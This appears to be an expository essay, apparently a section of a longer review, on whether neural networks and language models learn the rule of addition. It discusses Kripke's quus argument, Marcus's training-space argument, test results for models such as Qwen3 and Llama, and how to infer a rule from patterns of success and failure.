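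A third comes from the theory of learning in the limit, in which a learner revises its hypothesis as examples arrive and may eventually settle on the truth. To judge whether all the numbers in an endless list are positive, a learner can start with "yes" and switch to "no" at the first counterexample, so it changes its answer at most once. The reply is that this assumes "positive" keeps the same meaning as the list grows, which the sceptic disputes.

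That reply would defeat any evidence, and it applies equally to people, since a maths teacher's past sums fit quus too. Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable" and rejected it. If the argument shows that a model's success doesn't prove that it adds, it shows the same about the teacher, so it can't distinguish the two.

Barman and colleagues use Kripke's own solution to distinguish people from models. Other people continually correct a speaker, whereas a model at test time faces a fixed list of questions. But developers correct models too, for example through reinforcement learning. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that a community's practice determines which answers count as correct but doesn't explain the ability that produces them.

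Researchers can also try to predict a model's answers to sums they have not tested, which is easier than answering Kripke's question of what the model means by "+". They can reasonably prefer simpler hypotheses when making these predictions. The philosopher David Lewis argued that addition is a more natural candidate than quaddition, which treats some cases differently for no reason. Critics answer that speakers know what they mean without comparing hypotheses, but researchers who study a network from outside have to compare them. However, a function that looks simple to a person may not be the one a network learns most easily.

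### Testing the rule separately from the answer

A correct answer doesn't show how a model reached it, so Barman and colleagues propose testing directly for abstraction (replacing particular numbers with variables) and recursion (applying the same step repeatedly). They tested ten models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters.

The abstraction test pairs 214 GSM8K problems with new stories that need the same formula. In one problem, Janet's hens lay 16 eggs a day, of which she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to write (a − b − c) · d, then apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps back 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each, for a total of $3,485.

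Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B solved the new stories directly 91.6% and 90.2% of the time. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%. With numbers of up to 13 digits, these formula scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4%, and Llama 3.1 70B's score fell from 59.3% to 2.3%.

Most of the fall on large numbers seems to come from the arithmetic. Qwen3-32B wrote correct formulas for 191 problems in both conditions, but calculated the right answer for 181 of them with ordinary numbers and only 90 with large ones. It did hardly better, at 45.3%, when it was given the variables' values and didn't have to write a formula. The models also had to answer within 1,024 tokens, and the Qwen models had their reasoning mode switched off.

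The recursion test gave models a written procedure for addition. At each step, they had to add the last digit of each number and the carry, put the resulting digit in front of the answer so far, and delete the digits they had used. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% on 5-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit numbers. Its written steps reveal more than its score. For 55,900 + 40,560, it deleted the right digits but wrote 0 for every digit of the answer. These steps implied a total of 100,000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96,460.

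This was typical, since only 28 of the model's 594 correct sums matched the result of its own steps. It evidently found the rest some other way, unlike Codex, whose correct sums always came with correct steps. A model can therefore reach a correct sum without using the procedure it was given, and its failure to follow that procedure doesn't show that it has none of its own.

In a geometry test, models had to apply a stated criterion, such as one for whether points lie on a line. OLMo 2 32B gave the right yes-or-no answer 57% of the time but a sound derivation 18% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, so the derivations are the better measure here.

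### Marcus's training space

Kripke asks what could justify any continuation. The psychologist Gary Marcus made a more specific argument in *Rethinking eliminative connectionism* (1998). He argued that the neural networks popular at the time could not learn to extend a rule outside their "training space", which is roughly the set of inputs that combine features seen in training.

His best-known example, which also appears in *Relations between Variables* in Marcus (2003), is a network that has to copy binary numbers. Its training examples are the even numbers 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, so the last digit is always 0. The test input is 1111. People asked to continue the pattern usually answer 1111. Some networks answer 1110, which fits the examples just as well.

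The error comes from how these networks learn. Each digit has its own input unit, and training changes the weights leaving that unit in proportion to its activity. The last input unit is always at 0 during training, so its weights never change, and the last output unit learns only to produce 0. What the network learns about copying the other three digits doesn't transfer to the fourth. By contrast, 0110 is a new number but lies inside the training space, because each of its digits has occurred in that place.

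Marcus accepted that networks can represent rules. If a single unit holds the entire number as a quantity, a connection with a weight of 1 copies any number and a weight of 2 doubles it. Such a network applies the rule to numbers of any size because its design allows little else. A network that uses several units per number can represent the rule but doesn't have to.

Transformers avoid part of this problem because they use the same weights at every position, so what they learn about a digit in one place can help in another. The position signals remain a weak point unless training covers all of them, as it does with Abacus embeddings.

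Marcus's argument still largely applies to whole symbols. For example, Futuhi and Sturtevant's planner failed on an unfamiliar block number. A sum such as 12,168 is a milder test for a model trained on numbers up to 999, because every digit appeared in its training data and only the thousands and ten-thousands places are new.

### A criterion based on what the network computes

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, September 2026) proposed that a system generalizes outside its training distribution only if the representation it uses has the same structure as the process that generated the data. A close approximation fitted to examples is not enough under this criterion, which is meant to cover both unfamiliar symbols and larger values.

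The criterion requires both that the network can represent the right function exactly and that the training data determine which function that is. A ReLU network can represent |x|, which consists of two straight pieces, and it extrapolates correctly if the training data include the point where they meet. It can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if the training data include only three of them, the network will not produce the other 47.

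Rocha and colleagues show that a network can fit its training range well and still fail outside it. They trained networks on sin(x² + y²) at points between 1 and 2.2 units from the centre. A network built from sine functions fitted these points at least six times as closely as a ReLU network. Farther out, its error was above 1, although the function only varies between −1 and 1. A search over formulas recovered the exact function when the researchers gave it sine as a building block. Without sine, it returned a wrong formula with no warning.

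A system can learn by approximation and still reason through an algorithm that works outside its training range, since that depends on the computation that produces the answer. For example, the program ∂ILP trained on integers from 0 to 6 and extracted a logical rule that works for integers of any size. Mohsenvand's success with an exact reading of learned scores also fits this view.

The criterion is harder to apply to digit-by-digit addition. A column has only 200 possible cases, and a network can fit all of them in training. If it then rounds each result to a digit, its small errors disappear and every column's output is exactly right. Rocha and colleagues say that turning a fitted output into a definite choice doesn't make it exact, because the fit covers only some of the possible inputs. That reason doesn't apply to a column, where the fit can cover every input.

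The proposed counterexample to this criterion would be a continuous system that makes no such definite choices but stays exactly right on inputs chosen to make it fail. Language models always choose definite tokens, so no score they achieve could provide that counterexample. Applying the criterion also requires knowing what a network computes, which is usually in doubt, so it is more useful for deciding what to look for inside a model than for testing its behaviour.

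### Competence and performance

People who know long addition also make mistakes on 60-digit sums. Someone who makes a mistake in 0.5% of columns will get only about 74% of such sums completely right. Linguists, following Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which also depends on attention, memory and time.

The philosopher Jared Warren has suggested a way to describe competence at sums too long for anyone to finish. A person would die before reaching the end of such a sum, but is still disposed to carry out the step for each column correctly. Warren calls this a composite disposition to give the right answer, as Guardo (2021) explains in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*.

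Guardo objects that such accounts don't justify choosing these dispositions over others, such as the disposition to make mistakes. That is a serious gap in a theory of meaning, but Warren's idea still suggests a test. Researchers can give a model a correct intermediate state at column 37 and ask for the next step. Meyerson and colleagues' million-step run worked similarly, with one move per call.

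Ordinary slips do not explain every failure. When Barman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on plain text, it got 94.4% of sums with up to 15 digits right. If it had the same small risk of error in every column, it should have got well over 80% right with one or two more digits, but it got 0.1%. Something else must have changed at that length.

### How people extrapolate

People don't always extend a pattern well. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, asked 108 students to learn how the amount of a substance affects arousal. In each of 200 practice trials, the students saw an amount between 30 and 70 as the length of a bar, set the length of a second bar to predict the arousal, and then saw the right answer. In the test, the amounts ranged from 0 to 100, and the students received no feedback.

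One group learned the curve y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12. The right answers ranged from about 177 to 210 in training, but the right answer at x = 100 is about 2. A student who repeated the answer to the nearest training example would say 177, while one who extended the curve's final slope in a straight line would say 77.

The students' answers went well beyond the range they had practised and followed the general shape of the functions, but they had systematic errors and varied widely between individuals, especially on this curve. Seeing 50 different training amounts instead of 8 made no difference. DeLosh and colleagues found that a model that stores individual examples and extends them in straight lines matched the answers better than two models that learn a rule and one that only stores associations. So on unfamiliar functions, people seem to behave somewhat like a ReLU network outside its training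 range.

Later studies show that how people extrapolate depends heavily on the test conditions. *Data Availability and Function Extrapolation* found that people who see examples one at a time tend to expect straight lines, while people who see all the data at once can continue complicated curves. *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning* (2021) argues that people may know more about a rule than their predictions show.

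A fair comparison between people and models would therefore have to match several conditions:

- **Teaching.** Schoolchildren learn addition from explained steps and corrections, while many of the small transformers saw only sums and answers.
- **Working.** A model that answers at once resembles a person doing mental arithmetic, and a model with written reasoning resembles a person with paper.
- **Familiarity.** The numbers, symbols and layout should be about equally new to both.
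- **Scoring.** If people may check their work, models should have the same chance, and one wrong digit should count equally against both.

It is hard to compare people and models under matched conditions, because we can't limit an adult's experience to sums of three-digit numbers, as we can a network's. Without such a match, people's ability to add long numbers is weak evidence that a model that fails to add them lacks something people have.

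### From failure to "no rule"

A model may fail on larger numbers because it has only memorized regularities. It may also have learned the right steps but fail because it loses its place, encounters token positions it wasn't trained on, spreads its attention over too many tokens, or reaches its output limit. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers test both whether a model can represent the number and whether it can apply the procedure.

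Shintani's test with leading zeros partly separates these explanations. If a model can add 49 and 7 but fails on 0049 + 0007, its errors on 4,812 + 7,356 are weak evidence about whether it has learned addition. Researchers can then remove the obstacle, as Mohsenvand did with soft attention, and repeat the test without further training on the task. If the model still gets single steps wrong when the layout is familiar and it is given a correct intermediate state, that is much stronger evidence that it has no rule.

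### From success to "rule"

Success is convincing only if the numbers were outside the training range, and for most pretrained models only the developer can check this. Even then, the design may have supplied part of the rule, or the model may have used outside software or heuristics that hold for large numbers.

The size of the test also matters, because a perfect score on 100 sums is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. Random sums also rarely include some of the hardest cases. A carry can run through ten neighbouring columns if every pair of digits adds up to 9, but the chance of that is one in ten billion. A model that fails only on such carries would pass almost any random test.

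A test is more informative when it uses inputs on which addition and a specific rival rule give different answers. For example, 77,778 + 22,222 distinguishes addition from a rule that looks only one column ahead for carries. No set of tests can exclude every rival rule, since a sceptic can always invent another, but tests can exclude the rivals that networks are known to learn.

### From slow decline to "rule with noise"

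A gradual fall in accuracy as numbers get longer can come from occasional slips in a general procedure or from a defective rule. For example, a model that predicts each carry by checking only the next column to the right, and guesses when that column adds up to 9, would get about 5% of digits wrong. It would solve about 60% of 10-digit sums and 36% of 20-digit sums, much like a model that applies the full procedure but makes random errors on 5% of columns.

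Averaging accuracy across networks can also hide sudden failures. If ten networks each fail suddenly at a different length, their average accuracy declines in small steps. Researchers should therefore look at each network separately.

Repeating the same sums helps distinguish random slips from a defective rule, because random slips occur in different places each time while a defective rule produces errors in the same places. The errors in *AI-rithmetic* suggest that models estimate carries noisily. Whether this counts as applying the rule depends on how reliably repeated attempts correct those estimates.

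### From a circuit to either conclusion

Looking inside a model gives information that its answers don't contain, but a circuit found on small numbers, like a test on small numbers, doesn't show how the model handles larger ones. The bag of heuristics in Llama 3 8B could be part of a longer procedure, and a circuit that looks like column addition may stop working when the columns are farther apart.

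A model can contain the right information and still fail outside its training range. Barman and colleagues trained probes to read the last digit of a sum from inside Llama 3.2 1B. After ordinary fine-tuning, the probes were right 12.7% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing. After training with number features, they were right 84.8% of the time, but the model still failed on longer numbers.

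A stronger test would change the carry inside the model while it adds numbers longer than any it was trained on, and check whether the next digit changes as the rule requires. It could also look for a part of the network that acts differently above some threshold, as a network that computes quus must from 57 upwards. An untrained position signal can have this effect, because it changes the calculation at a particular length even though no example taught the model to do so.

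For very small networks, researchers can extract the whole procedure, as Papazov and colleagues did in the form of rule tables. Kripke objected that a real machine is finite and can break down, so we need a standard besides its behaviour to tell which outputs are faults, and for addition that standard is arithmetic. It remains an open question whether the network keeps following its table on very long inputs, and the evidence for that still comes partly from experiments.
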